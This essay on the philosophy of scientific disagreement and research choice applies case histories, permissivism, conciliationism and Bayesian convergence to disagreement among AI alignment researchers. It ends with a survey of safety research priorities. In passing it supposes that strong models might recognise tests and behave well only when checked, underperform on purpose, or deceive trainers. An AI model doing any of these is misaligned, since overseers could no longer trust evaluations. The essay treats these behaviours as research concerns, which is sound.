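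Lamont's own evidence changed most minds there. Walter Pitman, a Lamont researcher, noticed that a magnetic profile from the survey ship *Eltanin* was plainly symmetrical. The profile, Eltanin-19, also covered a long series of reversals. Earlier profiles had been less convincing. In a memorial to Pitman, Malinverno describes one with only some symmetry, which fitted the hypothesis only if the rate of spreading had varied. Pitman and Heirtzler reported in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (1966) that the Eltanin-19 pattern matched the known reversals of the past 3.4 million years if the floor had spread at 4.5 centimetres a year. The symmetry was hard to explain if the crust was stationary, because there is no obvious reason why material coming up through cracks would form matching stripes on both sides.

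Sediment cores gave separate evidence for the reversals themselves. Neil Opdyke's team measured the cores' magnetism from top to bottom and found the same sequence of reversals that other geologists had found in dated volcanic rocks, according to Eos, an earth science magazine. Heirtzler and Le Pichon had proposed the rival model in 1965, but by 1968 they were assuming sea-floor spreading in a joint paper, which Current Contents later featured in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980).

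This history supports only part of Lichtenstein's thesis. Lamont's priorities help explain why its researchers took so little interest in sea-floor spreading at first. But Ewing also thought the hypothesis was false, and said so clearly until the data changed his mind, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. The evidence that ended the dispute was also evidence about whether the hypothesis was true. It may have persuaded Lamont's researchers so quickly because it was the kind they respected. If so, the observatory's priorities affected what would change their minds as well as what they worked on.

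### Studying a single odd kernel

Barbara McClintock's work on maize is a better case for Lichtenstein's thesis because her theory had no rival. In the mid-twentieth century she studied unusual colour patterns in maize kernels and concluded that pieces of chromosome can move in response to changes inside the cell. Most other geneticists studied heredity, often in bacteria and other simple organisms, and had little interest in her question of how an organism controls its own mutations.

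McClintock thought her colleagues were so keen on counting kernels that they overlooked the single odd one. She looked for the simplest explanation that fitted her observations, but her preference for complexity affected which observations she tried to explain. Two scientists may therefore agree about what makes an explanation good and still see little value in each other's work.

McClintock was right that some genes move, but at first she wrongly thought they existed only in multicellular organisms. Her colleagues doubted her partly because they had not found such genes in bacteria, where other researchers later found them.

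### Laudan's rule

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a more definite way to decide what to pursue. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he compared "research traditions", or families of theories that share assumptions and methods. He said that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, after allowing for the difficulties it has created, and pursue the one that is solving problems fastest.

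Suppose an old tradition has gone from 40 solved problems to 42 in the past five years, while a new one has gone from 2 to 10, and all the problems matter equally. Laudan would accept the old tradition because it has solved more problems, and pursue the new one because it is solving them faster. A scientist can do both without inconsistency. The rule also gives young traditions a chance, because they can deserve attention before they match an older rival's total.

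Comparing research traditions by their rate of problem-solving requires people to agree on what counts as a problem. McClintock's colleagues would have given her little credit for explaining a pattern that they didn't think needed explaining. The rate also has to be measured per researcher, or it will favour popular traditions. And a tradition that nobody has tried yet, as Copernicus's was when he started, has no rate. Lichtenstein concludes that the rate of problem-solving is only one of several things that make a programme worth pursuing.

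### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, cared more about whether a programme predicts anything new than about how many problems it solves. He thought that each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its researchers refuse to give up, so when a prediction fails, they change other assumptions. In a 1970 essay, he called a programme *progressive* if such changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away known facts.

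Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, astronomers tried the same solution and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein later explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. Proposing an unseen planet to save the theory was reasonable in both cases, and only later observations showed which proposal was progress.

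Sea-floor spreading did well on Lakatos's test because Vine and Matthews's hypothesis implied symmetrical stripes before anyone had a really clear example. Such successes seem to be rare, though. According to the slides on Frankel's history, theories in the continental drift controversy rarely solved problems they were not designed to solve, while participants often disposed of counterexamples, usually by arguing that the other side's data were unreliable. So people applying the test may have very little of the evidence that counts most.

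Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that the test never requires a researcher to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover later, so without a time limit she can always stay and hope. Even with a limit, she can ask why she shouldn't wait a little longer, since the programme might recover the day after the limit expires. Feyerabend concluded that the test permits anything, although it sounds strict.

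Researchers seem to have given up on continental drift too soon. Šešelja (2026) argues in *Scientific Disagreements*, a set of lecture slides, that the theory deserved pursuit in the 1920s. Alexander du Toit had added new evidence and Arthur Holmes had proposed a mechanism, but a number of North American earth scientists ridiculed the theory, and researchers largely abandoned it for thirty years. However, its return depended partly on surveys of the ocean floor from the late 1950s onwards, so it isn't clear how much sooner geologists would have accepted drift if more of them had kept working on it.

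Lakatos replied in 1971 that he meant his test for judging a programme's record, not for advising individual scientists. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits that its record is poor and that she is taking a risk. He added that journals may reasonably reject her papers and that funders may refuse to pay for the work.

This is a good answer for the individual researcher, but the funder still has to decide how long to wait. I think the funder can solve part of that problem by comparing programmes, as Laudan does.

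A funder can stop supporting a programme without showing that it will never recover, as long as the same money would probably do more good in another programme. Feyerabend is right that this standard sets no date for stopping, and she may still be wrong about the prospects of either programme.

### Do the criteria usually conflict?

Kuhn's argument that competent scientists can choose different theories depends on the claim that their criteria for choosing often conflict. The philosopher Samuel Schindler has tested this claim with a survey and a case study.

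*Theoretical Virtues* (Schindler 2022) reports a survey that asked natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about the qualities of a good theory. The three groups ranked these qualities in very similar orders, and all of them cared more about a theory having simple principles than about its assuming few kinds of things. But social scientists in particular thought simplicity was a reason to believe a theory, while philosophers did not.

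Schindler infers that choosing between theories is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested. The survey is evidence against the idea that scientists' preferences vary without limit. But a group can have a clear average ranking of criteria while its members disagree, and even people with the same ranking may choose different theories. If two people both put accuracy above simplicity, one may still give up a little accuracy for a much simpler theory while the other would not. The survey was also about accepting and believing theories, so it is weaker evidence about which theories scientists would choose to work on.

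The case study comes from particle physics. In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed a model that treats electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactive decay, as parts of a single interaction. The model implied that a neutrino could bounce off another particle and remain a neutrino, which physicists call a weak neutral current. They had little reason to expect one. An earlier search had produced 11 candidate events but no real evidence, and Haidt (2019), a physicist at the German laboratory DESY, says physicists were discouraged.

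Physicists made little effort to test the new model until Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman proved, in the early 1970s, that theories of this type give finite answers where earlier ones had given infinities. The proof contained no new observations, but it made the experiment seem much more worthwhile. In 1973 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported finding neutral currents. An American team's results first supported the finding, then seemed to contradict it, and finally agreed with it.

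According to *Kuhnian theory-choice, the GWS model, and the neutral current* (Schindler, 2013), physicists chose the Glashow-Weinberg-Salam (GWS) model of the electroweak force when the experimental evidence was not compelling. They chose it because it had more of the qualities of a good theory than any of its competitors. They could weigh those qualities however they liked and still reach the same choice.

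This shows that the criteria don't always conflict, but one case can't show how often they do. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* gives Darwin's theory as another example and calls it superior to creationism in every respect, but doesn't go through the criteria one by one. The model of Glashow, Weinberg and Salam gained much of its advantage from the proof, so physicists deciding what to work on in the late 1960s, before the proof, faced a harder choice than those deciding what to accept a few years later.

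Schindler also argues that a theory is very likely to be true if scientists with different preferences all accept it. Suppose a theory starts with a 1% chance of being true, and each of ten scientists is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If their judgements are independent, their agreement raises the probability to about 91%. In a review of Schindler's 2018 book, *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, Nyrup objects that the judgements are not independent, because the scientists judge theories by much the same qualities. Consulting a thousand slightly different barometers doesn't make a weather forecast nearly certain if air pressure is only a moderately good guide to the weather. If the ten scientists were in effect repeating a single judgement, the probability would rise only to about 2%.

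### What case histories can and can't show

These histories are good evidence that able scientists with the same data have chosen different programmes. Such disagreements ended in several ways. Lamont's researchers changed their minds because of a clearer version of a kind of measurement they already trusted, and a mathematical proof persuaded particle physicists that an experiment was worth doing.

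It is harder to know what the scientists were thinking. Schindler uses the magnetic stripes as a case in which scientists *accepted* a theory because of its qualities, whereas Lichtenstein uses the same episode to show that they disagreed about what to pursue. Nyrup reports Schindler as arguing that supporters dismissed contrary evidence without much independent reason to distrust it. If they had only wanted to explore the theory, they could have left open whether that evidence was reliable. Hess's reply about the samples fits Schindler's description rather well. But Hess and Heirtzler may have been making different kinds of judgement, in which case neither interpretation would fit the whole dispute.

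Nyrup also asks whether Schindler picked the scientists who suit his argument. Rosalind Franklin thought some of her experiments were clear evidence against a helical structure for DNA. Francis Crick and James Watson disregarded that evidence and turned out to be right, but this doesn't show that Franklin was unreasonable at the time. Hess's confidence that the sample dates were wrong looks impressive now because he also turned out to be right. If the sea floor had not been spreading, historians might have cited him as a scientist who couldn't admit he was wrong.

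Philosophers also tend to choose episodes with a famous winner. For every neglected theory that later succeeded, there may be dozens that scientists were right to neglect. To find out how often persisting with an unpopular programme leads to success, someone would have to list every programme in a field at a certain date, whether or not it later succeeded, and follow each one.

### Two ways alignment may differ

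Alignment research may have a deadline, because AI systems could become dangerous before researchers know how to align them. Geologists lost time by neglecting continental drift, but they could still study the ocean floor when they returned to the theory. A neglected alignment agenda might recover too late to help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agenda has a 30% chance of producing a usable method within three years, and that another has an 80% chance of producing an equally good one, but only after fifteen. If researchers are sure of having three years, the slower agenda is the better choice only if the chance of having fifteen is above 37.5%. Two people who agree about both agendas could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how much time is left.

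Some of the systems that alignment researchers worry about also do not exist yet. Pitman could settle much of the argument about the sea floor because a ship had already measured it. Researchers who want to prevent a takeover by far more capable AI systems can't measure those systems, and they disagree about how much they can learn from present ones. Researchers who study harms from systems already in use have less of this problem, since they can examine those systems now.

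## Whether the same evidence can support two rational opinions

Alignment researchers disagree about whether methods that work on present AI models will carry over to much stronger ones. Two well-informed researchers may read the same papers, yet one may think this likely and the other unlikely. Different weights on the criteria for a good agenda can't explain their disagreement, because it is about a matter of fact. The methods will either carry over or not, so one of the researchers is leaning the wrong way. Philosophers disagree about whether that researcher must also have reasoned badly.

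### Two definitions

*Uniqueness* is the view that, for any body of evidence and any claim, only one attitude to the claim is rational for someone with that evidence. *Permissivism* is the opposing view that, in at least some cases, the same evidence makes more than one attitude rational. The attitude may be belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or a *credence*, which is a probability that measures how confident someone is.

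Permissivists can accept that some evidence supports only one rational opinion. For example, anyone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of one half. Smith's *Permissivism* (2023) also distinguishes the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally differ from the stronger view that one person could rationally adopt either attitude. Whether researchers can rationally disagree depends only on the first view.

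Permissivism seems obvious to many people when they think of particular cases. Careful palaeontologists have studied the same fossils and disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to call half of them irrational. According to *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, defenders of uniqueness can explain such cases in three ways. One expert may have evidence the other lacks. The evidence may support a single imprecise attitude, such as a range of probabilities, that includes both opinions. Or at least one expert may have made a mistake.

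Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, doubts that hidden evidence explains the dispute about dinosaurs, because palaeontologists get nearly all their relevant evidence from books and papers that they can share. This is less true of alignment researchers. Someone who trains models at a company may have seen many unpublished experiments fail, and her contract may stop her from describing them. Some apparently rational disagreement about H probably exists only because each person hasn't seen the other's evidence.

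Another argument for permissivism is that uniqueness requires implausible precision. Schoenfield points out that if uniqueness is true, there must be some number of black ravens that makes it rational to believe all ravens are black, when one fewer would not be enough. General principles of reasoning, such as preferring the best explanation, don't seem to determine that number, or to show that the probability of a hypothesis is exactly 0.37. Replacing the exact probability with a range, say from 0.3 to 0.5, makes the requirement less extreme, but the ends of the range would still have to be exact. This is a good argument that two people can rationally differ a little, but a much weaker one that probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 could both be rational.

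### White's pills

The philosopher Roger White started the current debate in 2005 with several arguments for uniqueness. One is that evidence for a claim counts equally against its denial, so the same evidence can't support both. Permissivists answer that evidence supports a claim only relative to some way of weighing evidence, and that more than one way is rational.

White's better-known argument uses a pair of pills, one that would make you believe a claim and one that would make you disbelieve it. Suppose you have no evidence about the claim and swallow one at random. If you remember how you got your belief, you can't sensibly keep it, because you know you were just as likely to end up with the opposite one. Now suppose a permissivist studies some evidence and decides that belief and disbelief are both rational responses to it. White thinks the permissivist is no better off than someone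 who took a pill, because her preference for her own answer seems arbitrary if both answers are equally rational.

Schoenfield replies that people have different *epistemic standards*, or ways of forming opinions from evidence. Several standards are rational, and anyone who holds one of them thinks it is a better guide to the truth than the alternatives. A researcher therefore has a reason to refuse the pill. If it changed her opinion but not her standards, she might end up with an opinion she should reject by her own standards. If it also changed her standards, it would leave her with ones she now considers less reliable. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but a defender of uniqueness has the same difficulty when he says which standards are the only rational ones.

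This explains why a permissivist needn't treat her own opinion as arbitrary, but it also means she has to regard some of her opponents as perfectly rational and yet less likely to be right than she is, on the same evidence. Smith reports David Christensen's objection that this amounts to claiming a way to reach the truth other than reasoning well. Smith adds that a researcher with such standards could never discover, by examining her own, that someone else's were better.

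Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec defend permissivism without assuming that people must prefer their own standards. They imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but reason about it by different methods. On every question, nine reach the true answer and one does not, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is right 90% of the time, so it seems rational for each to believe her own answer, including the one who is wrong. Someone who forms a belief by taking a random pill has no such record of accuracy to rely on.

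If you learn only that one other person in the room disagrees with you, your chance of being right falls from 90% to 50%, because one of you is wrong and you don't know which. Smith discusses a similar case and concludes that both people should suspend judgement. Permissivists can accept this if they say that two conflicting opinions can both be rational only while the people who hold them don't recognise this. That version of permissivism is easier to defend, but it does little to justify continued disagreement between researchers who have argued with each other for years.

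### Caution and boldness

William James observed that people want to believe truths and avoid errors, and that these goals conflict. Someone who believed everything would believe every truth but also every falsehood, and someone who believed nothing would avoid both. The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggests that rational people may balance the two goals differently and so respond differently to the same evidence. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* adapts an example from Kelly in which two people agree that their evidence favours the Democrat in an election. The one who cares more about believing truths gives the Democrat a probability of 0.7, while the one who cares more about avoiding error gives 0.6.

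Horowitz argues that this doesn't work for probabilities. Philosophers measure the accuracy of a probability with a *scoring rule*. A common rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the probability's distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.7 therefore receives a penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim is 70% likely expects an average penalty of 0.21 if she keeps her probability at 0.7, and 0.22 if she moves to a more cautious 0.6. Other acceptable rules penalize confident mistakes more or less heavily, but under each one she expects to do best with the probability she already has.

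Under any of these rules, she also expects to do best if she updates on new evidence in the standard Bayesian way. So if two people share their evidence and still end up at 0.7 and 0.6, the difference must come from their *priors*, the probabilities they held before the evidence arrived. Horowitz considers some rules that would let people's aims make a difference, but a person who followed them would sometimes have to change her opinion without learning anything new.

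Aims can still affect what people say. If two researchers both give H a probability of 0.8, the bolder one may write that present methods will scale while the more cautious one writes that nobody knows. Asking them for their probabilities would show that they agree.

### The restaurant bill

Whatever people rationally believe at first, they have to decide how to respond when they discover that they disagree. Suppose two friends who are equally sober and equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen, who introduced the example, thinks both should become much less confident in their answers, and nearly everyone agrees with him about this case.

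*Conciliationism* extends this judgement to other disagreements between *epistemic peers*, people about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question at hand. On this view, each peer should move towards the other's opinion when they disagree. Adam Elga's equal weight view specifies how far. Before doing the sum, each friend should estimate her chance of being right if they disagree. Between peers that chance is one half, and it should stay one half after they disagree. She can't use her own calculation as evidence that her friend has slipped, because that calculation is what they disagree about. But if her friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, she could reasonably suspect a slip, since she would have said in advance that anyone giving such an answer was probably wrong.

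According to *steadfast* views, someone may sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2006) knows that many people reject his beliefs about several disputed questions, but he considers those beliefs rational and argues that the disagreement alone is no reason to give them up. Suppose the friend who said $43 did the sum correctly. The figures on the bill support her answer, and the opinions of two equally reliable people arguably cancel out, leaving only the figures as evidence. But the friend who did the sum wrongly would find this argument just as persuasive, and neither can tell which of them made the mistake. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion counts for something alongside the original evidence.

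Jackson and LaFore point out that permissivism makes it easier to be steadfast, because if two opinions are rational on the same evidence, a peer's disagreement need not mean that anyone has been irrational. But a researcher who wants to know whether H is true should also worry about reasoning well but reaching the wrong answer, as one person in Titelbaum and Kopec's room always does. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* makes a similar point about philosophers, who want to know which view is true as well as whether their opponents have reasoned correctly.

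Conciliationism seems to undermine itself. Able philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice should become less confident in it, and perhaps stop following it. Elga replied that conciliationists may make an exception for conciliationism. He used David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine whose editors recommend one toaster but also tell readers to follow a rival magazine, whose editors recommend a different one. Readers can't follow both pieces of advice. Elga thinks any basic method of forming opinions must endorse itself to avoid this problem, so he doesn't consider the exception special pleading.

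However, his steadfast opponents could claim the same exception for their own method. Christensen instead accepts that conciliationists should sometimes doubt conciliationism, but denies that this makes it false. I find this reply more convincing, because advice can be correct even when a reasonable person has grounds to doubt it.

When conciliationists meet several people in turn, the order of the meetings can also affect their final opinion. Suppose a researcher at 0.8 talks to a colleague at 0.2 and then to one at 0.6, and splits the difference each time. She ends at 0.55, but would have ended at 0.45 if she had met them in the opposite order. She can avoid this by recording everyone's original opinion and averaging them all at once, which gives 0.53.

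### Are alignment researchers peers?

The two friends have split many bills, so they know how often each of them is right. Researchers have no such record for H, and correct predictions about past generations of models would be weaker evidence about a much larger jump.

Elga noticed that people in large disputes rarely consider each other peers. They disagree about many related questions, and each treats the other's answers as signs of poor judgement. For example, a researcher who expects AI systems to deceive their trainers may distrust anyone who doesn't, even before they discuss H. This distrust can be reasonable, but it also gives her an excuse to dismiss nearly every critic.

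Researchers who share training, employers or social circles may not have reached their views independently. If ten colleagues learned to think about H from the same supervisor, their agreement adds little evidence, as with Nyrup's barometers, and an outsider who reached her view separately may deserve more weight than the tenth colleague. A researcher who simply moves towards the views of whoever she talks to will mostly move towards those of her own circle.

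She may also learn that she believes H only because she happened to join an AI company, and that she would have rejected it on the same evidence if she had joined a theory group. Schoenfield discusses a religious believer who learns something similar about the community she grew up in, and compares two principles. Under the first, people should lose confidence in a belief if, setting aside their reasoning about it, they would expect a significant chance that it was irrational. The second replaces "irrational" with "false".

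If you solve a logic problem and then learn that someone may have drugged your coffee to distort your reasoning, both principles imply that you should lose confidence in your answer. Schoenfield assumes that belief and disbelief in God are both rational responses to a believer's evidence, so only the principle about falsehood implies that the believer should lose confidence. She rejects that principle because it would require people to lose confidence whenever their evidence permits more than one rational opinion, even if nothing suspicious had influenced them, and then there would be no such cases left.

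A defender of uniqueness could accept this reasoning and conclude that there are no permissive cases. But alignment researchers have reason to worry even if Schoenfield is right. A company not only teaches its staff a way of weighing evidence but also pays them, and they may find it painful to conclude that its methods will fail on the systems it is about to build. Theorists have a professional interest in H being false. These are reasons to suspect that a researcher's belief is irrational, so by the principle Schoenfield accepts, researchers should lose some confidence in their beliefs.

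### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for a claim if three conditions hold:

- *Common prior*: they gave everything the same probabilities before either of them learned anything.
- *Bayesian updating*: each has revised those probabilities by Bayes' rule in the light of what she has learned.
- *Common knowledge of opinions*: each knows the other's present probability, each knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

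The conclusion holds even if they have learned different things and never tell each other what they learned.

An example shows why it isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Maya learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ruth learns only whether it is the 4. The claim is that the card is the 1 or the 4.

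Suppose the card is the 1. Maya knows it is low and gives the claim a probability of one half. Ruth knows it isn't the 4 and says one third. Each can work out the other's probability, yet they rationally disagree. But Ruth thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Maya would know only that it was high and couldn't tell whether Ruth's probability was one third or one. So their opinions are not common knowledge.

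Now suppose they talk. Ruth says "one third", which reveals that the card isn't the 4. Maya says she is still at one half. If the card were the 3, she would now have said zero, so Ruth infers that it is the 1 or the 2 and moves to one half as well.

The proof starts from what is common knowledge between Maya and Ruth. Maya's probability for the claim is part of that common knowledge, so it must be the same number whatever she might have seen that is compatible with it. Her average probability over all those possibilities is therefore also that number, and this average is the probability of the claim given what is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Ruth. Because they share a prior, their averages are equal, and so their probabilities are too.

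The condition that most clearly fails among alignment researchers is the common prior. They come from machine learning, mathematics and philosophy, and have different expectations about trained systems before they look at any particular experiment. Even if these expectations came from earlier evidence, nobody can trace them back far enough to show that everybody started with the same prior, and permissivists doubt that there is a single rational starting point.

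Researchers' opinions usually aren't common knowledge either. Researchers publish arguments more often than probabilities, and a reader may not know whether a published number already takes other people's opinions into account. Bayesian updating also at best approximates how people reason. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't show that persistent disagreement is irrational, even when experts debate for weeks without converging. Still, Ruth learned something when Maya didn't change her mind. When a careful colleague hears a good argument and keeps her view, that is some evidence that she knows something relevant.

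### Reading one result in two ways

If people start from different priors, shared evidence may bring them together or drive them apart. Suppose Maya and Ruth are alignment researchers, and that Maya gives H a probability of 0.80 while Ruth gives it 0.20. An experimenter takes a method that stops small models from deceiving users and applies it to a much larger one. The larger model doesn't deceive anyone in a thousand trials. (The experiment and all the numbers are invented.)

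Maya thinks such a perfect result had a 30% chance of happening if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false, so it is three times likelier under H. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if H is true ÷ chance of the result if H is false)

Maya's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1. If Ruth accepts the same ratio, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4.

Ruth might instead think the model recognised the test. If H is false, she expects strong models to behave well whenever they detect a check, so she thinks a perfect result had a 60% chance. She agrees with Maya that the chance was 30% if H is true, since a model that isn't changing its behaviour for the test will usually fail a few trials. She therefore considers the result half as likely if H is true as if it is false, and her odds on H fall to 1:8.

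| Researcher | Probability of H before | How likely the result is under H | Probability of H after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.80 | Three times as likely | 0.92 |
| Ruth, if she agrees with Maya | 0.20 | Three times as likely | 0.43 |
| Ruth, if she suspects the test | 0.20 | Half as likely | 0.11 |

Both people update correctly, yet the gap between their probabilities shrinks from 0.60 to 0.49 if they agree about the likelihood ratio and grows to 0.81 if they don't.

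One can check whether Ruth is just explaining away an unwelcome result by asking how she would have responded to a different one. If a perfect result lowers her probability for H, learning only that the result was not perfect would have to raise it. On her figures, an imperfect result had a 70% chance if H is true and a 40% chance if H is false, so that news would have raised her probability to 0.30. (A very bad result could still have lowered it.) If she would have become more doubtful either way, she is reasoning badly, because she could have lowered her probability before anyone ran the experiment. She can make her interpretation more credible by writing down in advance how each result would change her opinion.

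Repeating the experiment may not resolve the disagreement. If both accept the threefold ratio and treat the results as independent, five perfect results raise Maya's probability for H to 0.999 and Ruth's to 0.98. But if Ruth still thinks each result is half as likely if H is true as if it is false, the same five results lower her probability to below 0.01. Finding out whether the model recognises tests would be more useful. If experimenters could show that the model had no way to tell it was being tested, Ruth would lose her reason for rejecting Maya's ratio.

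### Agreement in the long run

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people with different priors can expect to agree eventually. If two Bayesians will see the same endless series of observations, and their priors give zero probability to exactly the same events, each is certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will become arbitrarily close.

For two people's opinions to converge, their priors have to agree about what is possible over the whole endless series of observations, not only over each finite part of it. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time in the long run, and another is certain that the figure is 60%. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but each gives zero probability to the other's long-run figure. They will never converge, however often they toss the coin, although they would have if each had given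 the other's figure even a 1% chance. A researcher who is certain that strong models will fake good behaviour in every possible test is in much the same position.

The theorem also sets no time limit for agreement, so Maya's and Ruth's opinions can diverge for a long time without contradicting it. It concerns their predictions about what they will observe, so it guarantees that they will agree about H only if those observations eventually reveal whether H is true. Experiments on present models may never reveal this, and observations of much stronger models may come too late.

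### Belief and choice of work

If Maya and Ruth decide that they are peers and both move to 0.5, they can still work on different agendas. Horowitz contrasts belief with ordering at a diner, where a person who likes salty food should order the fries and a person who likes sweet food should order the ice cream, and each can see that the other has chosen well. Choosing a research agenda is like ordering food in this way, because people differ in what they value and in what they can do.

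Suppose Maya is a good engineer. Her experiments on present models would prevent 10 units of harm if H is true and none if it is false, while her work on agent theory would prevent 2 units either way. Ruth is a mathematician. Her experiments would prevent 4 units if H is true and none if it is false, while her work on theory would prevent 3 units either way.

If Maya and Ruth both give H a probability of 0.5, experiments are worth 5 units on average for Maya and 2 for Ruth, so Maya should do experiments and Ruth should do theory. Maya has reason to switch only if her probability falls below 0.20, and Ruth only if hers rises above 0.75. Maya's probability could therefore fall from 0.92 to 0.5, and Ruth's could rise from 0.11 to 0.5, without giving either of them reason to switch.

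This distinction also helps in assessing an argument for uniqueness. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz argue that people call opinions rational to encourage reliable reasoning, so that they can trust each other's testimony. They think this works best if all rational people use the same reliable rules. Smith replies that a community whose members use different methods is less likely to get stuck with unreliable ones. Researchers could get some of that protection without disagreeing about H, because people who share an opinion can still test it in different ways.

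So one can't infer what researchers believe from what they work on. Ruth would do theory at either 0.11 or 0.5, so counting theorists could easily give the wrong number of people who reject H.

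## What surveys of AI safety researchers show

Several groups have surveyed AI safety researchers about their beliefs. The most detailed survey about research priorities is *Expert Survey* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 responded.

### Rating 105 research areas

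Most of the people invited had written papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of the areas. Respondents picked the categories they had expertise in and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well. They made 546 assessments, about ten each, between December 2024 and March 2025.

For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

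- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

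O'Brien and colleagues scored each area's "promise" by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability, with a maximum score of 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question.

Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first for promise, with a score of 21.25. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, and evaluations of deception and related behaviour came third. Mathematical theories of why deep learning works were at or near the bottom. Two areas of agent theory, decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), ranked 53rd and 59th out of 76.

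Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area an above-average score of 4 or more on both questions. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because people were mostly rating their own fields, and few researchers spend years on something they consider unimportant or hopeless.

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much raters disagreed about each area. Variance is roughly the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. The combined variance below is the average of the variances for importance and tractability.

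| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 0.29 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 0.34 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 2.56 |
| Verifiable architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 2.80 |

The researchers surveyed agreed most strongly about work on latent capabilities, which looks for harmful abilities that a model has but doesn't show, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose. They disagreed most strongly about verifiable architectures, which are AI systems designed so that people can prove things about their behaviour. The next strongest disagreement was about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a neural network that represent particular concepts and carry out particular computations.

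Every rating is a whole number from 1 to 5, so the averages and variances partly reveal the individual ratings. All sixteen raters must have agreed that work on latent capabilities was tractable, and fifteen that it was important, with one neutral. For the importance of verifiable architectures, seven or eight of the twelve raters must have given a 5 and three or four a 1 or 2. At most two gave a 4 (mild approval), although the average was 3.92. Their tractability ratings were also far apart, with five 5s and three 1s. The seven people who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis split either four to three or five to two in its favour, and none was neutral.

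### Changing the weights

The survey makes it possible to test, with real ratings, how much the choice of an agenda depends on the weights. Evaluation methodology, which is research on how to test AI systems well, scored 4.14 for importance and 4.20 for tractability. Access control, which here means protecting the systems through which people can reach a model's internal numbers, scored 4.75 and 2.75. A funder could take a weighted average of the two criteria:

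score = weight × importance + (1 − weight) × tractability

| Weight on importance | Evaluation methodology | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 4.16 | 4.15 |
| 80% | 4.15 | 4.35 |

Access control comes out ahead once importance gets more than about 70% of the weight. Two funders could therefore accept every rating in the survey and still choose differently, as Kuhn would have expected. Giving importance 80% of the weight can be reasonable. The tractability question covered spending of $10 million over two years, so a low score on it should matter little to a government that can spend far more for far longer.

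Evaluation methodology has a larger lead on the promise score, 17.4 to 13.1, and would still lead by 72 to 62 if the funder squared importance before multiplying. But Okasha's method needs meaningful ratios, and "agree" (4) does not express twice as much agreement as "disagree" (2). If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would fall just behind tamper-proofing for computer hardware, 6.56 to 6.61, although it leads by 13.06 to 12.76 on the original scale.

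An agreement scale also combines how large an effect a respondent expects with how sure she is of it. One respondent may give an area a 5 because she is certain it would reduce the risk somewhat. Another may give a 3 to an area she thinks has an even chance of removing most of the risk.

### A two-year deadline

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts slow research at a disadvantage. Suppose a respondent is sure that one project would produce a useful safety test within eighteen months, and that a second would produce nothing measurable for four years, then a method that prevents three times as much harm. She might give the first project 4 for importance and 5 for tractability, and the second 5 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives the first project a promise of 20 and the second 5. If the question had allowed ten years and $50 million, the same beliefs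 might have led her to give both projects 5 for tractability, and the second would have scored higher, 25 to 20.

This is why O'Brien and colleagues separately list the areas that scored well on importance but much worse on tractability. Access control has the largest gap. The list also includes several other areas of security, as well as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has even when its overseers can't check the answer.

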